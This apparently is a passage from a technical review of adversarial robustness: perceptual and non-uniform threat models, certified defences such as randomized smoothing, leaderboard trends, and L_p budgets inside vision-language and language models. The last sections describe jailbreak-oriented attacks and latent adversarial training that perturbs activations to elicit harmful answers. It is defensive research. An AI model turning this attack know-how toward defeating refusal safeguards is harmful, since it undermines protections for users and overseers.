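The perturbation (0, 0.3) runs parallel to the boundary, so it could never change the label. It still has a threat of 0.5 because it has a component along slanted directions that do reach the boundary. At 45 degrees, for instance, the boundary is 0.42 away and the perturbation's component is 0.21, half that distance.

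Muthukumar and colleagues prove that the true label never changes within the set of perturbations with a threat of at most 1. If a perturbation δ changes the label, its direction is unsafe and the label changes somewhere before the end of δ. This means δ is longer than the distance g, so its threat is above 1. A classifier that is always right is therefore robust at threshold 1, and training for this kind of robustness does not conflict with accuracy, whereas training for L_p robustness can.

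The converse is false. The last row of the table shows a harmless perturbation with a threat above 1, so a classifier can be robust at threshold 1 and still fail on changes it should ignore. Computing the exact threat also requires the true label of every possible input, so anyone who could compute it would already have a perfect classifier. The exact threat therefore does not avoid the difficulty that Tramèr and colleagues had proved, that finding a perfect distance is as hard as classification.

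### The version that uses training images

In practice, Muthukumar and colleagues replace the unknown boundary with training images. From each class they pick k = 50 images that point in directions as different as possible. At an input x, the direction from x to each stored image x̃ of another class counts as unsafe. They estimate that the label changes after a fraction β = 1/2 of the distance to x̃. With β = 1, a perturbation that goes nearly all the way to x̃ would have a threat below 1 in that direction, although the picture would already show the other object.

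With β = 1/2, the threat of δ towards one stored image is

2 δ·(x̃ − x) / ‖x̃ − x‖_2²,

and the overall threat is the largest of these values, or 0 if all are negative. Suppose x = (0.3, 0.4), and there are two stored images from other classes, A = (0.9, 0.4) and B = (0.6, 0.8). The three perturbations below have the same size under every L_p norm.

| Perturbation | Threat towards A | Threat towards B | Overall threat |
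|---|---|---|---|
| (0.15, 0.2) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (−0.15, −0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.2, −0.15) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

The threat also depends on the input. For another image of the same class at (0.5, 0.4), which is closer to A, the perturbation (0.2, −0.15) has a threat of 1 instead of 0.67.

Each stored image rules out everything beyond a flat boundary, so the perturbation set is an intersection of half-spaces, at most 49,950 of them on ImageNet. At threshold 1, each boundary lies halfway between x and a stored image, so a perturbed image is allowed if and only if it is at least as close to x, in Euclidean distance, as to any stored image from another class. An L_2 budget uses the same distance, but limits how far the image can move from x to a fixed amount, while PD's limit depends on where the stored images are.

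Because this set is convex, PGD can use it without the approximations that LPIPS needs. The quickest way to bring a perturbation back into the set is to multiply it by the ratio of the threshold to its threat. Like the rescaling that Erdemir and colleagues use, this usually misses the nearest allowed point. In the example, (0.4, −0.2) shrinks to (0.3, −0.15), while the nearest allowed point is (0.3, −0.2). Muthukumar and colleagues also describe a slower method that repeatedly moves the perturbation to the boundary it violates most. Because this method projects onto one boundary at a time, it does not always end at the nearest allowed point, although they call it exact.

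The theorem covers only the exact threat. If the true boundary is less than halfway to a stored image, or if no stored image lies in the relevant direction, the practical set can contain label-changing perturbations.

### Does it separate harmless changes from harmful ones?

Muthukumar and colleagues took 30 styles of common corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, at five strengths each. They applied all 150 corruptions to 5,000 ImageNet images and treated these changes as harmless. For harmful perturbations, they used the difference between two images of different classes, which turns one image into the other when added to it. They then compared the average threat under L_∞, L_2, DreamSim and PD.

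Many harmless corruptions were as large in L_∞ as a complete swap, so any L_∞ budget that excludes the swaps also excludes those corruptions. PD and DreamSim both had thresholds that excluded the swaps and kept most of the corruptions. For one photograph of a rose hip, four perturbations had the same L_∞ size of 240/255. Changing the colour saturation had a PD threat of 0.38, Gaussian noise 0.82, motion blur 1.30, and a perturbation that changed the class 3.16. PD correctly gave the class-changing perturbation the highest threat, but a threshold of 1 would still exclude the harmless blur.

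The table shows the same comparison for a photograph of a lionfish with the corruptions at full strength. Each entry is the corruption's score divided by the score for swapping in a picture of another class, so lower is better.

| Corruption | L_∞ | L_2 | DreamSim | PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 98% | 70% | 56% | 15% |
| Motion blur | 73% | 23% | 28% | 13% |
| JPEG compression | 57% | 15% | 16% | 4% |
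| Brightness | 52% | 65% | 31% | 43% |
| Snow | 91% | 95% | 83% | 77% |

PD is best at recognising noise as harmless, because random noise points in no particular direction and its product with the difference between two photographs is close to zero. Brightening moves every pixel value the same way, so it points partly towards any brighter picture. Suppose a stored picture is 0.3 brighter than x on average, and the root-mean-square difference between them is 0.4. Brightening x by 0.3 everywhere then has a threat of 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.16 = 1.1 towards that picture, while random noise of ±0.3 has a threat of about 0. Across the 5,000 images, the weather corruptions averaged a threat of about 1.5 at the second of the five strengths, which is above a threshold of 1. Muthukumar and colleagues say that the strongest weather and digital corruptions remove most of the information in the picture, but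 they count these corruptions as harmless in their test.

The harmful perturbations in this test are also easy to recognise, because PD measures how far a change goes towards stored pictures of other classes, and a complete swap goes all the way. Pasting a pineapple over a goldfinch and leaving the background alone would be harder to recognise. Suppose the pineapple covers a tenth of the picture and exactly matches that part of a stored pineapple photograph, and the photograph differs from the original by the same amount everywhere. The threat towards the photograph is then 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so a threshold of 1 would allow the change unless another stored picture ruled it out. Muthukumar and colleagues did not test such perturbations, although an attacker with a limited budget is more likely to use one than to replace the whole picture.

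A variant called PD-S may help because it counts only the pixels of the main object, as identified by a segmentation model. In one example, changing only the background had a PD threat of 1.4 and a PD-S threat of 0, while changing only the object had a PD threat of 0.68 and a PD-S threat of 1.78. The published formula would give the same value for both measures when only the object changes, so the higher PD-S value suggests that the software also measures the distance to each stored image using only the object's pixels. That would raise the threat of the pasted pineapple to 2.

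Another variant, PD-W, gives more weight to changes towards similar classes, because a model should lose more robust accuracy for confusing an English foxhound with a fire engine than with an Irish wolfhound. PD-W therefore sets a tighter limit on changes towards the wolfhound.

None of the variants detects when an image no longer shows anything recognisable, because unsafe directions lead only to images of other classes. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that PD is not designed to detect inputs unlike the training data. This matters for the CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid, since most showed no clear object rather than an object from another class.

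### What happens to robust accuracy

Muthukumar and colleagues then tested six models from RobustBench on ImageNet. The attacker had to stay within both an L_∞ budget of 16/255, four times the usual one, and a PD threshold of 16/255.

| Model | L_∞ only | L_∞ and PD |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
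| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

A limit of 16/255 is 16 steps of an 8-bit file under L_∞, but under PD it is a threshold of about 0.06, far below the threshold of 1 in the theorem. A threshold of 1 would probably have excluded very little. If x and a stored image differ by 0.3 in every pixel value, the perturbation within the L_∞ limit that goes furthest towards the stored image has a threat of only 0.42. At a threshold of 0.06, the attacker can go just 15% as far in that direction.

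Every model scored higher under the combined limit. Muthukumar and colleagues take this as a sign that PD removes harmful perturbations, but the combined set is a subset of the L_∞ ball, so true robust accuracy can't fall, whichever perturbations PD removes. Cutting the L_∞ budget to 8/255 would also raise every score. To show that the excluded perturbations were harmful, the researchers would need people to label the excluded images.

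The attack also inflates the robustness scores. Muthukumar and colleagues ran standard AutoAttack under the L_∞ budget and then projected the result onto the PD set, so the search ignored the PD limit. Suppose a linear classifier has weights (3, 1) and gives an input a score of 0.5, the L_∞ budget is 0.3, and the PD limit lets the attacker lower the first feature by only 0.1. The L_∞ attack finds (−0.3, −0.3), which the projection shrinks to (−0.1, −0.1). This lowers the score by 0.4, too little to change the classifier's answer. An attack that searched within both limits would choose (−0.1, −0.3), which lowers the score by 0.6 and succeeds.

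The PD-W results suggest that the attack is imprecise. PD-W allows a subset of the changes PD allows at the same threshold, so true robust accuracy cannot be lower under PD-W than under PD. Yet measured accuracy is one point lower for three of the six models. Muthukumar and colleagues say that attacks adapted to a threat model often give lower and more accurate estimates, and they invite others to develop them.

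XCiT-L12 gains the most, 13 points, and moves from last place to fifth of the six. This could mean that many of the L_∞ perturbations that fool it move towards other classes, so that the L_∞ ranking is unfair to it. It could also mean that its errors are easier to undo by shrinking the perturbation. An attack designed for both limits would help to tell these explanations apart.

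## What can be proved when budgets differ between dimensions?

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the model's prediction. It does not cover perturbations outside that set, so the set's shape affects which attacks the proof rules out.

Most certification methods look for the largest L_p ball around the input in which they can prove that the prediction doesn't change. The ball can't extend past the nearest decision boundary, even if every other direction is safe much further out. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two points in a two-dimensional problem. Around the first, the boundary curves so that a ball is close to the best shape. Around the second, the boundary is close on one side only, and an ellipse covers a much larger area than the ball.

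The same is true of the linear classifier from earlier, which has weights (3, 1) and a score of 1.2. An L_∞ attacker with budget ε can lower the score by up to 4ε, so the largest uniform certificate is 0.3. An attacker who changes only the second feature has to move it by 1.2, four times as far, to change the decision.

### A separate certified limit for each feature

Liu and colleagues certify a box in which each feature j has its own limit ε_j. They look for the largest-volume box in which the prediction cannot change. The volume is proportional to the product of the limits, so they maximise the sum of log ε_j, which has its maximum at the same point and avoids multiplying hundreds of tiny numbers.

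For the linear classifier, we can find this box by hand. It is safe as long as 3ε_1 + ε_2 stays below 1.2, and the product ε_1ε_2 is largest when 3ε_1 and ε_2 are both 0.6. This gives limits of 0.2 and 0.6, and an area a third larger than that of the uniform box. But the limit on the first feature falls from 0.3 to 0.2, so the new certificate doesn't cover the perturbation (−0.25, −0.25), which the uniform one did. No safe box can have larger limits than the uniform one on both features, because a corner of the uniform box already touches the decision boundary.

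A deep network has no formula for the largest change an attacker can make, so Liu and colleagues bound it from outside:

1. From the limits ε_j, they work out the range of values that each unit in the first layer can take.
2. If a ReLU unit's input can be either negative or positive, they enclose its output between two parallel lines. For an input z between −1 and 3, the output lies between 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75.
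3. They carry these lines through the remaining layers. They also compute a cruder bound from the ranges alone, and keep whichever bound is tighter for each unit.
4. At the output, they get a lower bound on the score of the correct class and an upper bound on the score of every other class. If the lower bound is above all the upper bounds, no perturbation in the box can change the prediction.

The bounds have a slope with respect to each ε_j, so a gradient method can enlarge the limits, with a penalty for breaking the condition in step 4. If the condition still fails at the end, the algorithm shrinks all the limits by 1% at a time until it holds. The final box is therefore proven safe even if the search was imprecise. The true safe box may be larger, since the bounds get looser as the box grows and the network gets deeper.

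The table compares the largest uniform limit with the geometric mean of the non-uniform limits, averaged over test images. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so one step in an 8-bit image is 0.0078. All the networks are fully connected with three hidden layers, and the adversarial training used PGD with a budget of 0.1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Training | Uniform limit | Non-uniform limits, mean | Ratio |
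|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 |
| MNIST | adversarial | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN | ordinary | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| SVHN | adversarial | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

The ratio is the gain per feature, and the gain in volume is that ratio raised to the power of the number of features. A ratio of 1.13 on a 784-pixel digit therefore means a volume more than 10^41 times as large. This figure is correct but of little use to a defender. On SVHN, the ordinary network's uniform limit is less than a third of an 8-bit step, so it covers no change that an image file can record. The mean non-uniform limit is still just under one step.

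### What the shapes reveal about robust models

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, separate limits barely helped the ordinary networks but helped the adversarially trained ones a lot. The linear case suggests why. The ratio in the table for that case equals the arithmetic mean of the absolute weights divided by their geometric mean, which is 2/1.73 = 1.15 for the weights (3, 1). It becomes very large when a few weights are close to zero, because the box can then extend a long way in those features while barely shrinking in the others. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that robust deep networks rely on fewer features. For one digit, their robust network had certified limits of up to 0.4 on some pixels, four times its training budget.

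They also drew the limits as pictures for networks that tell a 1 from a 7. The ordinary network's picture was mostly noise. The robust network had small limits near the top, where a 7 has its horizontal stroke, and large limits along the vertical stroke that both digits share.

The pattern hardly changes from image to image. Liu and colleagues compared the lists of limits for every pair of MNIST test images using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists are proportional. The ordinary network averaged 0.977, with a lowest value of 0.50 for any pair, and the robust one averaged 0.996, with a lowest value of 0.91. Two random lists would score about 0.75. They conclude that the robust network has the simpler decision boundary, since a linear classifier would score exactly 1. Part of the similarity may come from MNIST, because the pixels near the border are blank in almost every digit.

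A large certified limit for a pixel means that the model ignores large changes to that pixel. This is sometimes wrong, as Tramèr and colleagues found when they tested a certified MNIST network.

### Proving robustness by adding noise

Bounding every unit gets too expensive and too loose for large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, does this many times, and returns the class that f chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer of g stays the same for every perturbation with an L_2 size below

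R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

p_A is the probability that f picks the most common class under noise, and p_B is the probability that it picks the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so 0.16 becomes −1, 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes 1 and 0.977 becomes 2. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.84 and p_B = 0.16, the radius is 0.25 × (1 − (−1)) = 0.5.

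The proof works because a small perturbation shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new distributions of copies overlap, so the votes cannot change much. Eiras and colleagues show that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most ‖δ‖_2/σ for every class. In the example, Φ⁻¹(p) starts at 1 for the top class and −1 for the runner-up, so the two cannot become equal until ‖δ‖_2 reaches 0.5.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly. The usual procedure is to guess the top class from 100 noisy copies, then classify 100,000 more to get a lower bound on p_A. The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and so does the certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound is only about 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ. More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to classify. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g, and the original network f may be as fragile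 as before.

### From a ball to an ellipsoid

Eiras and colleagues give each dimension its own noise level σ_i. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every perturbation with

√(δ_1²/σ_1² + … + δ_d²/σ_d²) ≤ r, where r = ½ (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This is a weighted L_2 norm with weights 1/σ_i. Dividing each coordinate by its σ_i gives the noise a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, so the 2019 result applies. The certified set is an ellipsoid that extends rσ_i along axis i. The proof also works for noise that is correlated between dimensions, but a full covariance matrix for an ImageNet image would have over 22 billion entries, so the method uses independent noise.

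They propose two ways to compare an ellipsoid with a ball. The superset test checks whether the ellipsoid contains the ball, which it does if its shortest half-axis, r times the smallest σ_i, is at least the ball's radius. The proxy radius is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid, which equals r times the geometric mean of the σ_i.

The two can give different answers. Suppose r = 1 and σ = (0.25, 1). The proxy radius is √(0.25 × 1) = 0.5, so the ellipse looks better than a uniform certificate with a radius of 0.4, and its area is 56% larger. But the largest ball inside the ellipse has a radius of only 0.25. The uniform certificate covers a change of 0.3 to the first feature alone, and the ellipse does not.

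When there are many dimensions, a weak spot in one of them barely changes the proxy radius. If r = 1 and a CIFAR-10 image has σ_i = 1 for every pixel value except one, which has 0.01, the proxy radius is 0.9985. The largest ball inside the ellipsoid has a radius of only 0.01, and the certificate does not cover a change of 0.02 to that one value. Volume is a reasonable measure if perturbations come at random from all directions, but an attacker looks for the direction with the least protection.

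Eiras and colleagues' method, ANCER, therefore uses both measures. For each test image, it starts from the best uniform noise level, which it finds with an earlier method by Alfarra and colleagues. It then adjusts all the σ_i over 100 gradient steps to maximise the proxy radius while keeping the uniform ball inside the ellipsoid.

The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified L_2 radius of at least the stated size. For ANCER, the radius is that of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid. The networks were trained in the ordinary way on noisy images, and each entry uses the training noise level that works best at that radius.

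| Dataset | Noise | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Average radius | Average proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | same for all images | 51% | 27% | 6% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | uniform, chosen per image | 62% | 39% | 14% | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | ANCER | 77% | 53% | 17% | 1.45 | 1.77 |
| ImageNet | same for all images | 56% | 41% | 19% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| ImageNet | uniform, chosen per image | 59% | 46% | 24% | 1.23 | 1.23 |
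| ImageNet | ANCER | 70% | 62% | 42% | 1.81 | 1.98 |

ANCER increased the worst-case radius as well as the volume, although its objective was volume. This is possible because noise with every σ_i at or above some level σ is the same as uniform noise at σ plus extra noise, which may help a network trained on noisy images.

ANCER searches under a relaxed version of the superset condition, and the condition did not always hold. On CIFAR-10 networks trained with a different method, MACER, ANCER certified 34% of images at radius 1.0, while uniform noise chosen per image certified 40%.

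### Why noise chosen for each input needs a memory

Suppose the defender chooses noise levels σ(x) for a clean image x and certifies the prediction at x. The certificate covers the classifier that uses σ(x). When the attacker submits x + δ, the defender sees only x + δ and chooses new noise levels σ(x + δ). The certificate at x does not cover the classifier that uses these new levels.

Eiras and colleagues adapt a remedy from Alfarra and colleagues. The system stores every input it has certified, together with its prediction and certified region. If a later input falls inside a stored region, the system can return the stored prediction. Overlapping regions could give conflicting answers, so Eiras and colleagues count every overlap as a refusal to answer in their published results. They found few overlaps.

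The optimisation adds relatively little time. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 2.7 seconds with ANCER and 1.6 seconds with fixed noise, while an ImageNet image took 147 seconds with ANCER and 110 with fixed noise. The memory is a bigger problem, because each new input must be compared with every stored one, so predictions take longer as more are made. Eiras and colleagues recommend the method for offline uses where speed is not critical, and suggest faster search structures and clearing the memory whenever the model is updated.

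The answers also depend on the order in which inputs arrive. If the altered image arrives before the clean one, nothing in memory protects it, so the system certifies whatever it predicts. If that prediction is wrong, the system may have to repeat the mistake or refuse to answer when the clean image arrives. The certified accuracies in the table are for the case where the clean test images come first.

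### Three ways to choose the noise

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, show that the same change of coordinates works for any smoothing method, including those for L_1 and L_∞. Their method, UCAN, can also add a fixed offset to each pixel value before the noise, which does not affect the proof as long as the offset stays the same. They test three ways to choose the noise:

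- By pattern: the noise is weakest at the centre of the picture, where the object usually is, and grows towards the edges.
- By dataset: a small network learns one map of noise levels and offsets for the whole dataset, together with the classifier.
- By certification: two small networks read each image and produce offsets and noise levels for that image alone.

The first two methods use the same noise for every input, so they are sound without a memory. They mostly increased the volume of the certified region. The dataset-wide noise also improved the worst-case radius modestly. The fixed pattern improved that radius slightly on MNIST but reduced it on CIFAR-10.

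The large gains came from the third way. On CIFAR-10 it certified 77% of images at an L_2 radius of 1.0 and 65% at 2.25, where the best earlier method in the comparison certified 23%. On ImageNet it certified 50% at a radius of 2.0, against 44% for ANCER, and 38% at 3.5, against 19% for the best other method with a result at that radius. ANCER did better on ImageNet at radii up to 1.5. The CIFAR-10 comparison also understates ANCER, because Hong and colleagues used its results on the MACER networks, where it certified 34% at radius 1.0 instead of 53%.

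For Gaussian noise and L_2 perturbations, UCAN and ANCER have the same formula for the certified set, so UCAN's gains must come from how it sets the noise and offsets, and from the accompanying training.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that noise which changes with the perturbation can invalidate a certificate, and they describe the memory as a drawback that earlier methods accept to keep their certificates sound. They drop the memory by computing the noise from the clean image x and using the same noise for every perturbed version of it. Their proof is valid for this classifier, but a defender who receives x + δ cannot run the classifier without knowing x. Their prediction algorithm instead generates the noise from whatever input arrives, so the noise can change with the perturbation, which is the problem the memory was meant to solve.

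In an extreme case, the network that produces the offsets could recognise the class of the clean image and return whatever offset turns that image into a standard picture of the class. With the offset held fixed, the classifier's input is then a slightly perturbed standard picture, which it nearly always classifies correctly, so the certified radius is very large. But if an attacker makes the offset network mistake a cat for a dog, the classifier receives a standard picture of a dog. The whole system is only as robust as the offset network, which has no certificate.

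There is no evidence that UCAN's networks go this far, although Hong and colleagues observe that the networks produce large offsets to compensate for strong noise. There is also reason to be cautious about their other results. They certify 70% of CIFAR-10 images under L_∞ at 8/255, compared with 25% and 32% for the two earlier smoothing methods they list. That is close to the 73.7% that Bartoldson and colleagues measured under AutoAttack. The 70% would have to hold up under an attack on the whole system, including the networks that choose the noise, before it could count as robust accuracy.

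### When a higher certified rate means a smaller set

Erdemir and colleagues also certified their networks for detecting Twitter spammers. They used linear programming, bounding each ReLU unit with straight lines much as Liu and colleagues do, and replaced the uniform L_2 ball with weighted sets. The table shows the share of 1,000 spammers that the network provably catches under every allowed perturbation, with ε = 0.3 throughout.

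| Certified set | Network with uniform training | Network with non-uniform training |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 34.7% | 43.0% |
| Weighted by Shapley values | 72.6% | 74.7% |
| Weighted by correlation with the label | 76.8% | 78.4% |
| Mahalanobis, either covariance | 80.2% | 81.3% |

Erdemir and colleagues conclude that non-uniform limits give better certification. But every row of the first column uses the same network, so the increase from 34.7% to 80.2% comes only from changing which perturbations are allowed.

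Suppose the linear classifier with weights (3, 1) gives three spammers scores of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.8. From the largest drops worked out earlier, it is certified to catch one of the three under limits of (0.4, 0.4), two under (0.1, 0.7) and none under (0.7, 0.1). The rate of two in three is reassuring only if real spammers face the limits (0.1, 0.7).

A smaller set always gives a certified rate at least as high as a larger one, but Erdemir and colleagues do not report the sizes of their sets. The sets can differ in size even with the same ε. The researchers standardised the features, so any correlation between features makes a Mahalanobis set smaller than the uniform ball with the same ε. With two features and a correlation of 0.62, its area is about a fifth smaller. With 31 features, many of them related, the difference in volume could be much larger.

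The correlation weights are harder to explain. As Erdemir and colleagues define them, no weight exceeds 1, so at the same ε the weighted set contains the uniform ball. Every spammer certified for the weighted set would be safe in the ball too, and the certified rate should fall below 34.7% instead of rising to 76.8%. The sets they certified must therefore differ from the published definition, perhaps because they scaled ε differently.

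They repeated the comparison with randomized smoothing, using certificates with an average perturbation length of 2.8. The uniformly trained network went from 51.0% with uniform noise to 61.1–66.5% with non-uniform noise, and the other network went from 61.8% to 67.1–90.1%. Matching the average length is fairer than matching ε, but two sets with the same average length can still have very different shortest axes.

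Each row of the table compares the two networks on the same set, which avoids the problem. The network with non-uniform training does better in every row, by 8 points on the uniform set, which was not designed to suit that training, and by 1 to 2 points on the others. This is evidence that the training helped.

The certified rates also do not apply to the attack that Erdemir and colleagues ran. The network with uniform training detected only 54.9% of the altered spammers, although 80.2% of spammers had a certificate for the Mahalanobis set. If the two samples of spammers are alike, at least a quarter of spammers had a valid certificate and still went undetected, because the attack made changes outside the certified set.

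## Where are L_p budgets still used, and what speaks for them?

L_p budgets remain the standard for image classifiers. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) tests a new method for fast adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with the customary L_∞ budget of 8/255 and AutoAttack. Fast adversarial training saves time by using very few attack steps, but the model sometimes suddenly loses its robustness during training. The new method reached a robust accuracy of 50.45%, 0.46 percentage points above the best earlier fast method, and did not collapse in any of four runs.

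### Has progress on the leaderboards stopped?

RobustBench ranks models by best known robust accuracy, the lowest accuracy that any accepted attack has produced. On 2 April 2026 it listed 98 defended CIFAR-10 models under an L_∞ budget of 8/255. The table shows how the record changed by year of publication. In WideResNet names, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width.

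| Year | Record | Network | Extra training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | WideResNet-34-10 | none |
| 2019 | 59.53% | WideResNet-28-10 | yes |
| 2020 | 65.87% | WideResNet-70-16 | yes |
| 2021 | 66.56% | WideResNet-70-16 | yes |
| 2023 | 71.07% | a variant of WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 73.71% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic |

The record rose by 22 points from 2018 to 2020, by 8 points in the next four years and not at all since. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the 2024 record model, which is still far below the roughly 90% they estimate for people. Much of the later gain came from larger networks and more images. Among WideResNet-34-10 models trained without extra images, the best result was 53.1% in 2019, 58.0% in 2022 and 57.3% for models from 2024.

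Some of the apparent gains disappeared under a stronger attack. MeanSparse, which removes small variations in a trained network's internal features, raised the 2024 record holder's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that replaced MeanSparse with a smooth approximation when computing gradients lowered the network's accuracy to 73.10%, below the 73.71% it had without MeanSparse. On the 2023 record holder, the same attack lowered accuracy with MeanSparse from 72.08% to 68.94%.

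On RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard, the best model under an L_∞ budget of 4/255 had a robust accuracy of 59.68% in late August 2025, according to the copy of the documentation on Ecosyste.ms. The best figure was 29.22% in 2019 and 38.14% in 2020. The second-best model had 59.56%, a difference of six images on the 5,000-image test. Both models come from 2023 preprints.

The flat record partly reflects how few new models reach the leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, and Ecosyste.ms recorded no changes to the leaderboard's code between the end of March and the end of August 2025. At least one strong result is missing from the ImageNet table. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack for a billion-parameter model trained on a billion images. The model was trained only against L_∞ attacks,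 but it also beat earlier L_∞-trained models by about 14 points under L_2 and 13 under L_1. So progress at a fixed network size has slowed on CIFAR-10, but larger models and datasets were still bringing large gains on ImageNet in 2024.

### Pictures given to language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and text as input and answers in text. The picture is still a list of pixel values, so an L_∞ ball and PGD apply to it unchanged. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, note that even large multimodal models trained extensively on human feedback are vulnerable to adversarial manipulation.

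How realistic the budget is depends on who uploads the picture. A user who wants a chatbot to break its rules can upload any picture, so a limit of 8/255 doesn't describe that attacker. The limit is more realistic when the attacker alters a photograph that somebody else will look at and then upload.

### Budgets inside a language model

A language model takes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can swap one token for another but cannot change a token by 0.01. However, the model turns each token into a vector of numbers, called its embedding. Each layer computes an output from these vectors and adds it to them, and the running totals are called the residual stream. Embeddings and the residual stream can both change by any amount, so researchers place the L_p ball around them.

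In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), one version of the model Llama 2 7B trains against L_2 perturbations of the embeddings and another against L_2 perturbations of the residual stream at the fourth layer. The second method is latent adversarial training. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives the practical reason for it, which is that it avoids the cost of searching for the worst tokens. In its targeted form it works as follows:

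1. Run a harmful request through the model up to the chosen layer and record the activations.
2. Use PGD to find a perturbation δ of the activations, with ‖δ‖_2 ≤ ε, that makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely.
3. Keep δ fixed and adjust the model's weights so that it refuses anyway.
4. Repeat with new requests.

If developers don't know which bad behaviour to expect, δ only has to push the model away from the desired answer. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) describes both forms and notes that the norm is usually L_2.

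*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses the same L_2 limit, 6.0, at the embedding and at layers 8, 16 and 24. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a limit of 2.0 at four depths in each of three models. If a token's vector has 4,096 entries, a budget of 2.0 spread evenly changes each entry by about 0.03, and a budget of 6.0 by about 0.09.

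Whether a budget is large depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between models, layers and dimensions. If one dimension has a standard deviation of 10 and another has 0.1, a budget of 2.0 can move the first by 0.2 standard deviations and the second by 20. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, the vectors usually differ in length from layer to layer, so a limit of 6.0 at both layer 8 and layer 24 probably allows different relative changes at each.

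Whitening would correct for this. It divides the activations by their spread in every direction, accounting for correlations, which makes the L_2 budget a Mahalanobis budget. The covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 17 million entries, so it is practical to compute, unlike the one for ImageNet images. Neither of the two published settings above uses whitening. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) trains with a "normalized random perturbation" added to one layer's activations. Normalising corrects for unequal dimensions only if it uses each dimension's own spread, not if it sets one overall length. The perturbation is also random rather than worst-case, and in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on images, training with random noise gave almost no protection.

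A fixed radius has another weakness when the model is being trained. If training doubled every activation at the perturbed layer and halved them again before the next layer, the model would give the same answers, but a perturbation of size 2.0 would have half the effect. A plain L_2 budget doesn't prevent this, although short training runs (60 steps in one of these settings, 500 in the other) leave little time for it.

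The ball also doesn't match what an attacker can type, since most points in it correspond to no text and many dangerous texts lie far outside it. The evaluation in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* includes an attack that puts 24 worked demonstrations before the request, which is a large change to the input. Latent budgets are therefore useful for training, but only tests with real text can show whether the resulting model is safer.

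### Cheap and exact to search

The common L_p balls have an exact projection that is fast to compute, but many sets that are more realistic do not. A poor projection makes a model look more robust than it is, as happened with several of the newer threat models.

The argument supports simple sets, but a separate limit for each feature is just as simple, and a weighted L_2 norm is only slightly harder.

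Mangal and colleagues add that methods developed for L_p balls are useful outside pixel space. The rotations of a picture do not form an L_p ball, but the angle is a single number, and a defender can limit it to an interval. With more than one such parameter, the defender again has to decide how to weight them. For example, a joint budget on an angle in degrees and a shift in pixels needs a rule for how many degrees count as much as one pixel. If the defender doesn't set this rule, the choice of units determines it.

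### Results that others can compare

Because the CIFAR-10 test has stayed the same, the scores of the 2018 model and the 2024 model can be compared. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* follows a published benchmark exactly and takes all its baselines from it without retraining them. Its gain of 0.46 points, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between runs, would be meaningless if each research group used its own perturbation set.

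RobustBench also accepts only defences that have generally non-zero gradients, give the same output for the same input and run no optimisation while they classify. Its organisers explain that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without being much more robust. Even with these rules, MeanSparse needed an attack designed for it, so a fixed perturbation set makes comparison possible only if attackers keep working on it.

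Scionis and colleagues point out that leaderboards compare models at a single ε, although guidelines have long recommended reporting the whole curve of accuracy against budget. In their comparison on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places in the ranking under L_∞ as the budget changed. They also note that the available benchmarks do not cover sparse perturbations, the kind that L_0 and L_1 budgets allow.

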